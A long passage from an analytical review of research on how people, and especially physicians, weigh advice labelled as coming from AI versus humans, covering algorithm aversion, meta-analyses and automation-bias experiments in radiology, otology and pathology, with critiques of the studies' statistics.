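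Dating and finance differ in many ways besides objectivity, so Castelo and colleagues also varied how objective a single task seemed. They advertised an algorithm's dating advice with and without a claim that studies favour "objective, quantifiable data" for choosing whom to date. The ad with the claim got more clicks, Boston University reports, but people may have clicked simply because it cited studies.

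A cleaner test used a single task, predicting the future value of a stock index. Some participants read that stock prices depend on numerical indicators, and others read that they depend on feelings and intuition. Reliance on the algorithm was 0.41 in the first group and 0.22 in the second. The gap nearly disappeared (0.40 and 0.36) among people who had also read that algorithms can make art and music and understand emotions. People can therefore accept an algorithm's help with a task that seems subjective. They appear to judge whether the algorithm has the ability the task needs, and a description of either the task or the algorithm can change that judgment.

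Logg's matchmakers may have preferred the algorithm for a question about romance because predicting a stranger's taste on a 100-point scale looks like a calculation, and because their alternative was the average opinion of 48 other strangers. A person who clicks on a dating ad, by contrast, is thinking about their own love life. The click also comes before any advice, so it measures which adviser people want to hear from, whereas Logg and colleagues measured how people used numerical advice they had already received.

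### Harder tasks

The same question about ability comes up when a task gets harder. Bogert (2021), in *Essays on the Human Propensity to Rely on Algorithms*, gave people identical advice labeled as coming from an algorithm or from a crowd, and varied the difficulty. Like Logg and colleagues, Bogert wanted to separate people's opinion of algorithms from their overconfidence in themselves. (The dissertation lists Logg's work among studies that fail to do this, although most of those experiments did compare two outside advisers.)

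The best-known of the three projects, published by Bogert, Schecter and Watson in 2021, used a counting task and found that people rely more on algorithms than on social influence as the task becomes more difficult. It makes sense to rely more on any adviser when unsure of one's own answer, but that would increase the weight of both kinds of advice and would not explain the extra shift toward the algorithm. Perhaps people who find something hard to count assume that other people would struggle too but a computer would not, in which case they would be responding to perceived computational expertise.

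Counting has a right answer that a machine could plausibly find. Schecter worries about decisions that only seem to have one. One example, in the University of Georgia's *People may trust computers more than advice from humans*, is a subjective decision that uses numbers about a person's earnings and credit rating, so people see it as "a good job for an algorithm". Such numbers can make a judgment look like arithmetic, much as the description of the stock market did in Castelo's experiment.

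### A nurse, an ethicist and a financial planner

Recent studies have tested the label on more consequential advice than song rankings and compared AI with human experts. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026), 1,502 American adults read conversations in which someone asked for health advice about eating eggs with high cholesterol, going to the emergency room with chest discomfort, or freezing their eggs. Participants were told that the answers came from a licensed nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT.

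People found the advice more credible when it was labelled as coming from the human nurse. On the first two questions, they rated its credibility at 3.53 out of 5 for the nurse, 3.13 for the AI nurse and 3.21 for ChatGPT. They also rated the nurse as more competent than the AI nurse by 0.58 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), and more benevolent by 0.50. The label had less effect on whether people thought the patient should follow the advice, which they rated at 3.36 out of 4 for the nurse, 3.20 for the AI nurse and 3.22 for ChatGPT. As a share of each scale's range, the gap between the nurse and the AI nurse was about 13% for competence, 10% for credibility and 5% for following the advice.

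The content of the advice mattered at least as much. Some participants read advice that matched common expectations, and others read advice that was accurate but surprising, such as treating the chest discomfort as acid reflux. Participants rated the surprising advice as less credible, by 0.20 points on the cholesterol question and 0.48 points on the chest question, regardless of who gave it. Because the surprising advice was accurate, rating it lower is underreliance in principle, though few people would blame a patient with chest discomfort for preferring the emergency room.

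The "AI nurse" scored no better than ChatGPT, so a label claiming medical training did not work as an authority cue. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, people did not consider the AI sources less politically biased than the nurse on the egg-freezing question. This is evidence against the idea that people see AI as more objective, although the typical participant saw no political bias in any of the advice, which left little room for a difference.

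People who agreed more with statements such as "I understand my health better than most doctors do" rated the AI nurse as somewhat more competent (a correlation of 0.18), but they did not rate ChatGPT any higher. Landrum and colleagues found this link in an exploratory analysis. Their study may also overstate how much a label ordinarily matters, because they excluded anyone who failed to identify the source correctly, and real patients may never notice who wrote the advice.

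If people avoid algorithms for subjective questions, they should be reluctant to take ethical advice from one. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compared answers from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, with GPT-4's answers to the same dilemmas, written in a similar style. The study randomly assigned 642 people to one of three conditions. People who saw only the dilemma preferred to consult an AI over a human expert 27.4% of the time. Those who saw both answers with their sources chose the AI's 46.8% of the time, and those who saw both without sources chose it 53.7% of the time.

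The first jump could partly reflect a change of question, and not just aversion fading once people see good advice. The first group said whom they would rather consult, while the others said which answer was more useful. Only the last two figures isolate the effect of the label, which lowered the AI's figure by about 7 percentage points.

Even that loss may be due more to the human's label than to the AI's. In the usefulness ratings Meincke and colleagues report, revealing the sources lowered the AI's average by about 0.15 on a seven-point scale and raised the expert's by about 0.24. Nahar and colleagues found something similar for comments on news stories, where the AI label had little effect and the human label made readers more lenient.

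In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) separated the effect of the label from that of the writing style. They wrote each piece of advice in the styles typical of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner and an online forum, keeping the facts, figures and recommendation the same. The 285 participants saw the advice with a correct label, a wrong label or no label. When there was no label, they rated the planner's style better than the AI's on 8 of 10 measures, so some of what looks like aversion to AI in other studies may be a dislike of how it writes.

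People rated the AI-style text 0.47 standard deviations higher, both on overall quality and on fit to the person's situation, when it carried an expert's label than when it had no label. This comparison measures the effect of adding an expert's name and does not show whether an AI label lowers ratings. It also comes from a descriptive analysis that Kapadia and colleagues say readers should not treat as confirmed causal evidence. In their main analysis, AI-style advice with its correct AI label also scored 0.40 higher on fit than the unlabeled version, so almost any label may have raised ratings of fit. The result for overall quality is more convincing, because the correct label did not significantly raise quality ratings.

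In all three of these studies, people compared AI with a credentialed human, and the human label had at least some advantage. In Logg's experiments, the human was a stranger or a group of strangers, and the algorithm had the advantage. A ranking of expert first, algorithm second and stranger third would explain both results. But none of these experiments varied the human's standing while keeping the task and the measure fixed. The recent studies also asked for ratings or preferences, whereas Logg and colleagues mostly measured how far people moved toward the advice.

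### What the meta-analyses add

The meta-analysis *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) pools two decades of research on consumers, with 76,142 participants, and finds mild aversion to AI on average (*d* = −0.21). It argues that this aversion depends strongly on context and is often an artifact of how researchers study it.

One such choice is whether people must act on the advice. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes a meta-analysis in which people preferred human advice when deciding whether to follow it, but rated human and AI advice about equally when they only had to judge it. Consistent with this, Antoniou's *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (2025) found no aversion when participants evaluated answers to economics questions. Landrum's and Logg's results do not fit the pattern. Landrum's participants preferred the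 nurse although they were judging advice to someone else, and Logg's favoured the algorithm although they had to decide how far to follow the advice.

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), by Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues, better explains when the label helps. It pools more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants and sorts them by whether people see AI as more capable than humans at the task and whether the task seems to need an answer tailored to the individual. The table excludes eight outliers. Positive numbers mean that people preferred AI. The last column gives the range that should contain the true effects of 80% of new studies.

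| AI seen as more capable? | Personalization seen as needed? | Average effect (*d*) | Range for new studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.27 | −0.14 to 0.67 |
| Yes | Yes | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 |
| No | Yes | −0.36 | −0.87 to 0.15 |
| No | No | −0.47 | −1.12 to 0.17 |

When personalization seems unnecessary, the average rises from −0.47 for machines seen as less capable to 0.27 for those seen as more capable. When people want an answer tailored to them, perceived capability makes no visible difference, and they prefer the human either way. Even when the machine seems capable and the task impersonal, the range expected for new studies includes zero, so people may not prefer the machine.

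The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* also tests the simpler idea that people trust machines with logical tasks and humans with emotional ones. Thirteen coders rated how much logical reasoning and emotion 93 decision contexts involved. People leaned slightly toward humans even for analytical tasks that needed no personalization (−0.20, where negative values favour humans and positive values favour AI). Emotion made little difference after accounting for capability. When the coders saw AI as more capable, the average was 0.07 for unemotional tasks and 0.18 for emotional ones. When they saw it as less capable, the averages were −0.53 and −0.50. This agrees with Castelo's stock-market experiment, in which reading about what algorithms can do mattered more than whether the task involved emotion.

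The weak point is that coders rated AI's capability, as MIT Sloan notes, and the original participants mostly did not. Coders can only estimate what participants believed about the machine, and the studies in each row differ in many other ways. To show that perceived capability causes the label effect, an experiment would have to change that belief while keeping the task the same. The stock-market experiment comes closest, but it concerned a financial index rather than a patient.

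If the pattern is causal, hospitals might not overcome patients' reluctance by telling them that an AI is more accurate than a doctor. Patients who think their own case needs individual attention would be in the second row of the table, where people see the AI as more capable and still prefer the human.

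## The same X-ray advice labelled as coming from an AI or a radiologist

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) is the most direct test of how an AI label affects whether doctors follow advice. The researchers gave 265 physicians in the United States and Canada advice about chest X-rays, and told half of them that it came from an AI and the other half that it came from a radiologist. Radiologists rated the advice lower when they believed it came from an AI, but they followed it about as often.

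### Two advisers with the same record

The physicians were 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them than radiologists. Each doctor worked through eight cases online. Each case included an X-ray that they could enlarge in a viewer, a short patient history, and advice that gave findings and a main diagnosis. Human experts had written all of the advice. The diagnosis was correct in six cases and wrong in two, which were chosen at random. The researchers supported each wrong diagnosis with plausible findings, and six other radiologists checked that the advice was believable.

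Half of the doctors read that the adviser was "CHEST-AI", a deep-learning model, and the rest read that it was "Dr. S. Johnson", an experienced radiologist. Both descriptions gave the adviser a performance record "on par with experts in the field". Each doctor had the same adviser throughout, because doctors who saw both might have adjusted their ratings to fit their general opinion of AI.

This is a fairer comparison than one between an algorithm and a stranger, but it limits what the experiment can detect. In a hospital, doctors might defer to an AI because they assume it is more accurate than a colleague. The researchers told the doctors in this experiment that the AI was about as accurate as an expert. The experiment therefore tests whether doctors respond differently to a machine with the same stated accuracy, for instance because they think it is more objective.

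For each case, doctors could agree with the suggested diagnosis, agree with a slight modification, or disagree and give their own. Gaube and colleagues measured diagnostic accuracy by whether doctors accepted correct advice and rejected incorrect advice, so a doctor who replaced a wrong diagnosis with another wrong one still scored a point. This measure suits a study of deference, but it may overstate how well the doctors diagnosed the cases.

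### Lower ratings, similar diagnoses

Doctors also rated the advice in each case from 1 to 7. Radiologists rated the advice 0.53 points lower when it was labelled as coming from an AI. Among the internal and emergency physicians, the difference was 0.22 points, which could be due to chance. The label did not significantly affect diagnostic accuracy in either group.

The experiment could still have missed a meaningful label effect. The radiologists' results are compatible with no effect, but also with one label roughly doubling the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). That would raise a 50% success rate to 67%.

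Even so, radiologists' lower opinion of the AI's advice did not visibly reduce their use of it. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the difference in ratings may have been too small to affect decisions. This is plausible. For example, if a radiologist accepts any advice they would rate above 4, a half-point drop changes the decision only for advice they would otherwise have rated between 4 and 4.5.

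The rating also mixed opinions of the advice with opinions of the adviser. It averaged doctors' answers to four questions about how much they agreed with the findings, how useful the findings were, how much they trusted the source, and whether they would consult it again. A radiologist could therefore give a lower rating because they didn't want to consult CHEST-AI again, even if they thought it had read this X-ray correctly.

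Another possibility is that radiologists gave the ratings they thought a doctor ought to give. Doctors seem to judge each other for relying on AI. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, by Yang, Dai and colleagues, 276 clinicians each read one of three descriptions of a physician, who either used generative AI as the main tool for a decision, used it to verify a decision, or did not use it. Clinicians gave lower ratings for clinical skill and overall competence when the physician visibly depended on AI, Medical Economics (2025) reports. Radiologists who expect to be judged this way have a reason to appear unimpressed by AI.

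But the radiologists in the X-ray experiment answered anonymously, so they had little reputation to protect. The difference in their ratings also remained when Gaube and colleagues controlled for the doctors' attitudes to AI, their knowledge of it, how strongly they identified with their profession and how much they valued its autonomy. Whatever the reason for the low ratings, a hospital can't find out whether its doctors rely too much on an AI just by asking them what they think of it.

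### How often doctors accepted wrong advice

Wrong advice reduced accuracy far more than either label did. Accuracy was about 40 percentage points lower with wrong advice than with right advice among radiologists, and about 38 points lower among the other doctors. The two groups behaved quite differently despite these similar drops. Gaube and colleagues report the shares in the first and third rows of the table, and the other rows follow from those shares and the drops in accuracy.

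| | Radiologists | Internal and emergency physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong advice both times | 27.5% | 41.7% |
| Accepted wrong advice once | 44.2% | 40.9% |
| Rejected wrong advice both times | 28.3% | 17.3% |
| Wrong advice accepted overall | 50% | 62% |
| Right advice accepted overall | 90% | 75% |

Radiologists were 40 points more likely to accept right advice than wrong advice, while the gap for internal and emergency physicians was 13 points. These less expert doctors were worse at telling right advice from wrong, but they did not defer more overall. Across all eight cases, they agreed with about 72% of the advice and the radiologists with about 80%. Gaube and colleagues write that doctors tended to agree with advice and that this was "particularly true for physicians with less task expertise", which is correct only for the wrong advice.

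The internal and emergency physicians might have done better by deferring more. Six of the eight diagnoses were right, so a doctor who accepted them all would have scored 75%. The radiologists averaged about 80%, but the internal and emergency physicians averaged about 66%. They were more likely than the radiologists both to accept wrong advice and to reject right advice. Rejecting right advice lost them more points, because they saw three times as much right advice as wrong.

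Gaube and colleagues call doctors who accepted wrong advice both times "susceptible" and those who rejected it both times "critical". Each doctor saw only two wrong diagnoses, so luck could produce nearly the same groups. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of accepting each wrong diagnosis, 25% would accept both and 25% would reject both, close to the actual 27.5% and 28.3%. If every internal or emergency physician had a 62% chance, 39% would accept both and 14% would reject both, compared with the actual 41.7% and 17.3%. The results therefore give little evidence that some doctors are consistently easier to mislead. This may be why none of the measured personal characteristics, such as years of experience, predicted who was susceptible.

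The gap between right and wrong advice depended on the X-ray. Two of the cases with large gaps tested well-known blind spots, the area behind the heart and the tops of the lungs, where readers often miss abnormalities. Doctors who don't think to check there have no findings of their own to weigh against a wrong diagnosis.

That doctor might also have made a mistake without any advice. The experiment had no unaided group, and doctors saw the advice before giving any answer, so the 50% and 62% figures do not measure how often the advice changed a doctor's mind.

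### The follow-up with only correct advice

Two years later, the team repeated the experiment with the same X-rays and the same two labels, but this time all of the advice was correct (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*). In half of the cases, each doctor also saw arrows pointing to the relevant part of the image. The main analysis included 222 of the 223 physicians who finished and covered six of the eight cases.

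Here the AI label did seem to make a difference. The odds of a correct diagnosis were 2.10 times as high with the AI label as with the radiologist label (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 3.59). For an internal or emergency physician facing a typical case, the model's estimated chance of a correct answer is about 85% with the radiologist label and 92% with the AI label.

That odds ratio of 2.10 applies only to X-rays without arrows. The model also includes an interaction term of 0.57, which lets the label's effect differ between X-rays with and without arrows. For X-rays with arrows, the odds ratio is therefore 2.10 × 0.57, or about 1.2, and the same physician's chance of a correct answer would rise only from about 93% to 94%. The difference in the label's effect between the two kinds of X-ray is uncertain, because the interaction was not statistically significant.

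Separate comparisons within each profession were also inconclusive. With the AI label, internal and emergency physicians scored 4.2 points higher and radiologists 3.2 points higher, but either difference could be due to chance. These results are compatible with the odds ratio because the separate comparisons used fewer doctors and averaged over X-rays with and without arrows, where the label's estimated effect was much smaller. The team also planned to recruit 128 doctors of each kind but recruited only 117 and 106. The evidence for an effect is therefore weaker than an odds ratio of 2.10 suggests.

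Because every diagnosis the doctors saw was correct, "accurate" in this study means that the doctor agreed. A doctor who examined every image carefully and a doctor who clicked "yes" without looking would both have scored 100%. The odds ratio means that doctors agreed more often with advice labelled as coming from an AI. This is a kind of algorithm appreciation, and in this experiment it could only help, by reducing underreliance.

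The experiment included no wrong advice, so it can't show overreliance. The AI label might have helped doctors recognise good advice, or it might have made them more willing to accept any advice. Either would raise the score here.

Gaube and colleagues left out wrong advice partly because, with only eight cases, a few errors might have convinced doctors that the adviser was incompetent. They argue that these doctors, like those in 2021, would have failed to reject wrong advice, because the two groups' accuracy with correct advice and no arrows did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.09). But how often doctors accept correct advice does not reliably predict how often they accept wrong advice. In 2021, the internal and emergency physicians accepted correct advice less often than the radiologists did, and wrong advice more often.

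### Ratings and confidence in the follow-up

The results of the 2023 study do not support the statement in its abstract that physicians rated AI advice higher than human advice. The estimated difference was 0.03 points on the seven-point scale (*p* = 0.77). Radiologists rated the AI's advice 0.02 points higher, and the other doctors rated it 0.04 points lower. In their discussion, Gaube and colleagues conclude that they found no convincing evidence of algorithm appreciation or algorithm aversion in the ratings.

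So the radiologists' lower opinion of AI advice had disappeared. To find out why, the team compared ratings of correct advice without arrows in the two studies. The average hardly changed for the human label (5.28 in the first study and 5.26 in the second), but rose from 4.96 to 5.28 for the AI label. The team thinks this is because doctors in the first study had also seen wrong advice, and people forgive an AI's mistakes less readily than a person's, as in Dietvorst's study.

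This explanation fits the numbers, but the researchers did not randomly assign which doctors saw mistakes. The second group took part two years later and had more experience, about ten years on average compared with six. The groups' measured attitudes to AI and knowledge of it did not differ in a way that would explain the change. Another complication is that nobody told the doctors in the first study which advice was wrong, and the radiologists accepted half of it. If mistakes caused the low ratings, the doctors who noticed them should have rated the AI lowest.

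Radiologists in the second study also felt more confident in their diagnoses when the advice was labelled as coming from an AI, by 0.32 points out of 7. The other doctors' confidence barely changed. Gaube and colleagues suggest that radiologists may think an AI examines images differently and has information they lack, so its agreement is better confirmation than a colleague's. Radiologists who think this would be crediting the AI with computational expertise, but the researchers did not ask doctors whether they believed it.

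The reported *p*-value for this difference, below 0.0001, is probably too low. In the model for all 222 doctors, the label's effect on confidence had a standard error of 0.10. For the radiologists alone, who were about half of the sample, it should be roughly 0.14. The difference would then be a little over two standard errors, with a *p*-value of around 0.02 or 0.03. The reported value may be lower because the analysis treated each radiologist's six answers as if they came from six different people.

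### Anchoring or equal authority

Gaube and colleagues think the advice in the 2021 experiment may have anchored the doctors. After seeing a diagnosis, doctors may have looked for features of the X-ray that fitted it and paid less attention to the rest. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, the team's post about the study, points out that doctors usually look at a case themselves before asking a colleague for advice and discussing it. Software is harder to discuss a case with, which could lead doctors to look for confirmation of the advice instead of evaluating the case critically.

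In the experiment, however, doctors received written advice from Dr. Johnson or CHEST-AI before answering, and could not question either one. Presenting the advice in the same way was necessary to isolate the effect of the label, but it removed most of the differences between asking a colleague and using a program. The study therefore does not show that an AI and a real colleague would influence doctors equally.

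Anchoring would explain why the label made no clear difference to the diagnoses, because it doesn't depend on the source of the advice. But doctors might also have treated both advisers as authorities. The researchers had described both as experts with equally good records, so giving them equal weight would be sensible. The wording of the advice could also have persuaded doctors, because the researchers had written findings to support each wrong diagnosis.

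A third adviser with little authority, such as a first-year medical student, would help to separate these explanations. If doctors accepted the student's wrong diagnoses as often as the expert's, authority would be an unlikely reason. That would leave anchoring and persuasive findings, which a version of the advice without findings could help to tell apart. If doctors accepted far fewer of the student's diagnoses, anchoring alone would not explain the original result. A group given no advice would show how many of the mistakes doctors make on their own.

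The conditions of the experiment may also have encouraged doctors to agree with the advice. The invitation said the study would take 10 to 15 minutes, which leaves less than two minutes per case, and the reward was entry in a raffle. No patient's care depended on the answers. Doctors at work might check an image more carefully, though they also have little time on a busy night shift.

### Whether the label still means the same thing

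Doctors' experience of AI has changed greatly since 2021, when CHEST-AI would have sounded like a specialised tool that few of them had used. In the American Medical Association's 2026 survey, more than three-quarters of physicians thought AI gave them an advantage in caring for patients, up from 65% in 2023. They expected some of the greatest benefits in diagnosis. If doctors now associate the label with a more capable adviser, they might defer to its advice more than they did in the first X-ray experiment.

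The AI label could also have become less impressive, since people who use AI every day see its mistakes. In the same survey, 40% of physicians were equally excited and concerned about AI. Among the general public, an AI label can still be a disadvantage, as Meincke and colleagues found for ethical advice.

*Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports a more recent randomised study of physicians who hold teaching posts in internal medicine. They rated AI-generated consultation advice, the kind a doctor requests from a specialist about a patient, as highly as a human specialist's. They also adopted the recommendations at nearly identical rates whichever source they thought the advice came from.

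This extends the earlier result to another kind of advice and to doctors who are far more used to AI. The internal and emergency physicians in the 2021 experiment also didn't rate AI advice significantly lower, so the new result doesn't show that doctors have become more accepting of AI. The radiologists in 2021 did rate it significantly lower, so repeating the experiment with radiologists would better test whether attitudes have changed. The nearly identical adoption rates also don't show why the doctors followed the advice, since both anchoring and equal respect for the two sources would produce them.

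If the label "AI" means something different to doctors now, the 2021 result may no longer show how much it affects their decisions. Experiments can't settle that question unless they also show some doctors the same advice under a human name. Wrong advice did damage under both labels in 2021, so that damage depends much less on what doctors think of AI.

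## Clinicians given deliberately wrong AI advice

The doctors in the X-ray experiment knew their adviser only from a short description. Doctors who use a tool every day also see its results, and a run of good results is a better reason for trust than a description. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed radiologists a series of good suggestions before giving them bad ones. With the bad suggestions, even radiologists with ten years of mammography experience got more than half of the cases wrong.

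### Ten right suggestions, then twelve wrong ones

The 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, with a suggested grade for each from what they believed was an AI system. A grade of 1 means nothing to report, 2 a harmless finding, 3 a finding that is probably harmless but needs another look within months, 4 a suspicious finding, and 5 a finding that is very likely cancer. The researchers counted any wrong grade as an error, whether it confused a 1 with a 2, which changes little for the patient, or a 2 with a 4, which can mean a needless biopsy or a missed cancer. The results therefore don't show how many patients the errors would have harmed.

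The researchers chose the suggestions themselves and used no real AI. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the society that publishes the journal, describes an interface that displayed a heatmap. The first ten suggestions were all correct. Of the next 40, 28 were correct and 12 were wrong. The table's figures for experience come from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

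| | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 11 | 11 | 5 |
| Average mammography experience | 5 months | 13 months | 130 months |
| Correct grades, right suggestion | 79.7% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| Correct grades, wrong suggestion | 19.8% | 24.8% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the average inexperienced reader graded two or three of the twelve mammograms correctly, and the average very experienced reader five or six. In a related experiment, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, 92 radiologists were right 78% of the time with correct suggestions and 28% of the time with wrong ones, according to VU Amsterdam's *AI better to be good!* (2023).

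Inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow a suggested grade that was too high. They scored 4.0 on Dratsch and colleagues' measure of bias, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced ones. Inexperienced readers may find a warning hard to dismiss because they would be to blame if it proved correct.

According to Diagnostic Imaging, inexperienced readers also gave the AI's accuracy a median rating of 9 out of 10 and their own grading skill a 2. They saw the AI as an epistemic authority, more likely to be right than they were.

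### A track record compared with a label

Unlike a label, which describes the kind of source that gave the advice, a track record is evidence about one particular source. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, the system was right on all of the first ten cases but only 70% of the rest. The paper explains that the first ten served to establish the system's credibility. A reader who began by treating every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely should, after those ten cases, expect the system to be right about 92% of the time, by the standard formula (10 + 1) / (10 + 2). A system that is really 70% accurate gets ten in a row right less than 3% of the time, so the readers had seen a very unrepresentative sample.

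Some trust in the system was therefore reasonable, at least for readers who could tell that its first ten suggestions were right. Specialists could check the suggestions against their own reading, but a reader with five months of experience could mostly see only whether the system agreed with them, which is weak evidence of its accuracy when they doubt their own grades. Jones and colleagues found that an AI's track record affected how persuasive it was when participants learned the correct answers, but made no clear difference when they didn't.

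Dratsch and colleagues had no group that skipped the first ten cases or saw errors among them, so the experiment can't show how much the error-free start contributed. Health Imaging's *How 'mindlessly' following AI guidance impacts radiologist performance* quotes their worry that radiologists who trust a system may "stop critically engaging with the AI results and start mindlessly following them". Reading times did fall over the session, but people also get faster with practice.

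### Images that were hard to begin with

A more serious gap is that nobody read the mammograms without suggestions. The researchers compared accuracy on mammograms with correct suggestions to accuracy on different mammograms with wrong ones. If the second set was harder, readers would have done worse on it anyway.

In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) asked 259 Swedish primary care doctors and medical students to classify 21 photographs of children's eardrums as showing a normal ear, fluid behind the eardrum or an acute infection. Participants then saw the same photographs in a new order, with probabilities for each diagnosis from an invented AI that was wrong about three of the photographs.

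| | Right advice: accuracy before → after | Wrong advice: accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 69% → 83% | 35% → 17% |
| Up to 5 years of experience | 64% → 81% | 40% → 24% |
| 6–10 years | 67% → 83% | 42% → 27% |
| 11 years or more | 71% → 87% | 56% → 36% |
| Everyone | 67% → 83% | 41% → 25% |

Accuracy was 58 points higher when the AI's advice was right than when it was wrong, close to the gap Dratsch and colleagues found for inexperienced readers. The advice accounted for 32 of those points, raising accuracy by 16 when it was right and lowering it by 16 when it was wrong. The other 26 points were there before anyone saw the AI, because the three photographs with wrong advice were harder. Nobody knows whether Dratsch's twelve mammograms were also harder.

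Doctors who agree with a wrong AI might have made the same mistake without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) describes consultations in which an AI suggested diagnoses, either on the doctor's screen or hidden in the background. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in 57% of consultations if they saw the suggestion and in 40% if they didn't. The difference could be due to chance, and most of the agreement would probably have happened without the AI.

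### How much experience protects

The most experienced doctors' accuracy fell from 56% to 36% on the photographs with wrong advice, the largest drop of any group in percentage points. Hedman and colleagues nevertheless write that wrong suggestions did not mislead these doctors.

The claim seems to come from a misleading score. Hedman and colleagues calculate an "automation bias" value for each group and say that the AI misled a group only if its value was above 1. The most experienced doctors scored 0.9. The value appears to be the number of right answers that participants gave up after seeing wrong advice, divided by the number they kept. For the whole sample that is 174 / 148, or about 1.2, which matches the published figure. A value of 0.9 therefore means that the most experienced doctors gave up about 47% of their right answers when the AI contradicted them. The students, with a value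 of 1.4, gave up about 58%, so experience helped only a little.

The most experienced doctors still had the highest accuracy with wrong advice, 19 points above the students. But they had been 21 points ahead on the same photographs without advice, so they lost about as many points as the students did. They stayed ahead because they were better at reading eardrums. The same could be true of Dratsch's very experienced radiologists, who were 26 points more accurate than the inexperienced ones when the suggestion was wrong.

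*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that experience protects doctors. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (bulges in a blood vessel) on 20 brain scans, once with a commercial AI and once without, at least four weeks apart. They first saw five examples in which the AI was right, chosen partly to build trust in it. The AI had flagged at least one harmless piece of anatomy as an aneurysm in half of the 20 scans.

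Without AI, all three experience groups were about equally good at dismissing those harmless spots. The three inexperienced readers rated them "certainly not present" 19 times out of 30. When the AI showed false alarms, they gave that rating only 7 times, and their recommendations for a follow-up MRI scan rose from 9 to 21. The three very experienced readers gave that rating 19 times both with and without the AI. The moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, which could be chance.

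The groups read the scans equally well at the start, so skill doesn't explain why only the novices clearly changed their ratings. But each group had only three people, so one unusually stubborn or suggestible reader could have changed its result considerably. The AI also helped the novices find every real aneurysm, up from 69% without it. Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up on the AI's findings for legal reasons even when they doubted them, so people can defer to an AI without believing it is more accurate than they are.

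### Pathologists under time pressure

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied deference to a working AI under time pressure. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI's estimate on screen. The AI was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others. In each round, the experts had only ten seconds per image for half of the images.

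The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells for direct DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (7%), an expert who had been right without the AI gave a wrong estimate after seeing the AI's wrong one. Earlier studies in other medical specialties found rates of 6% to 11%, according to Rosbach and colleagues.

Seven percent sounds small next to the results for mammograms and eardrums, but it is a share of all the estimates, including those where the AI was right and those where the expert had been wrong from the start. Measured in the same way, the ear infection study gives an even smaller figure, because participants gave up a right answer for a wrong one alongside wrong advice in 174 of 5,439 readings, or 3%. Yet only 322 of those readings combined a right first answer with wrong advice, and 174 is 54% of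 322. The same behaviour can therefore look rare or common depending on the denominator. (Some of these switches were probably just changes of mind. When participants and the AI had both been wrong at first, participants moved to the right answer 10% of the time with no help from the AI.)

The AI's advice also corrected experts who had been wrong 29 times, but it made correct experts wrong 38 times. Even so, it brought estimates closer to the true percentage on average. This is possible because a small error near 25% can put an estimate on the wrong side of that threshold, while a large improvement far from 25% can leave it on the same side.

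These harmful switches were equally common with and without time pressure, at 19 in each condition. The final estimates in those cases were off by an average of 28 percentage points under time pressure, compared with 19 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe, but with so few cases and such varied errors, the difference could easily be due to chance.

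The evidence that hurried experts relied more on the AI is stronger. Rosbach and colleagues used a statistical model to predict each expert's second estimate from their first estimate and the AI's. When experts had ten seconds instead of unlimited time, the weight on their own first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50, and the weight on the AI's rose from 0.41 to 0.48. A separate measure of reliance, on a scale from 0 to 1, also showed a statistically significant increase under time pressure, from 0.48 to 0.54.

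These weights probably overstate the AI's influence. The experts looked at each image again before giving their second estimate, which would agree with the AI's to some extent even if they hadn't seen the AI's, because both were based on the same cells. This affects the overall size of the weight more than its increase under time pressure, since a hurried look should tell an expert less about the cells.

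Relying more on the AI didn't make hurried experts less accurate overall. Under time pressure, experts' average error was 15.3 points without AI and 12.2 with it. When they weren't under time pressure, the errors were 13.6 and 11.7.

More experienced experts relied on the AI less. The estimated gap in reliance between those with under 5 years of experience and those with over 15 was about 0.18, although only two people were in the first group. Reliance was measured across both good and bad advice, so the more experienced experts may also have ignored some advice that would have helped them. Experts who were more confident in their estimates without AI also relied on it slightly less. Those who were more confident after seeing the AI's estimate relied on it more, though they may have felt confident because they agreed with it.

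### Sixty patients with an invented disease

None of the image studies in this section gave participants the correct answer after each case, so they had little chance to discover that the AI was unreliable. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, let doctors see what happened to every patient. In two online experiments, 223 people who said they were physicians treated fictitious "Lyndsay syndrome" patients with an unproven drug. An AI had given each patient a meaningless label, either highly or "lowly" sensitive to the drug.

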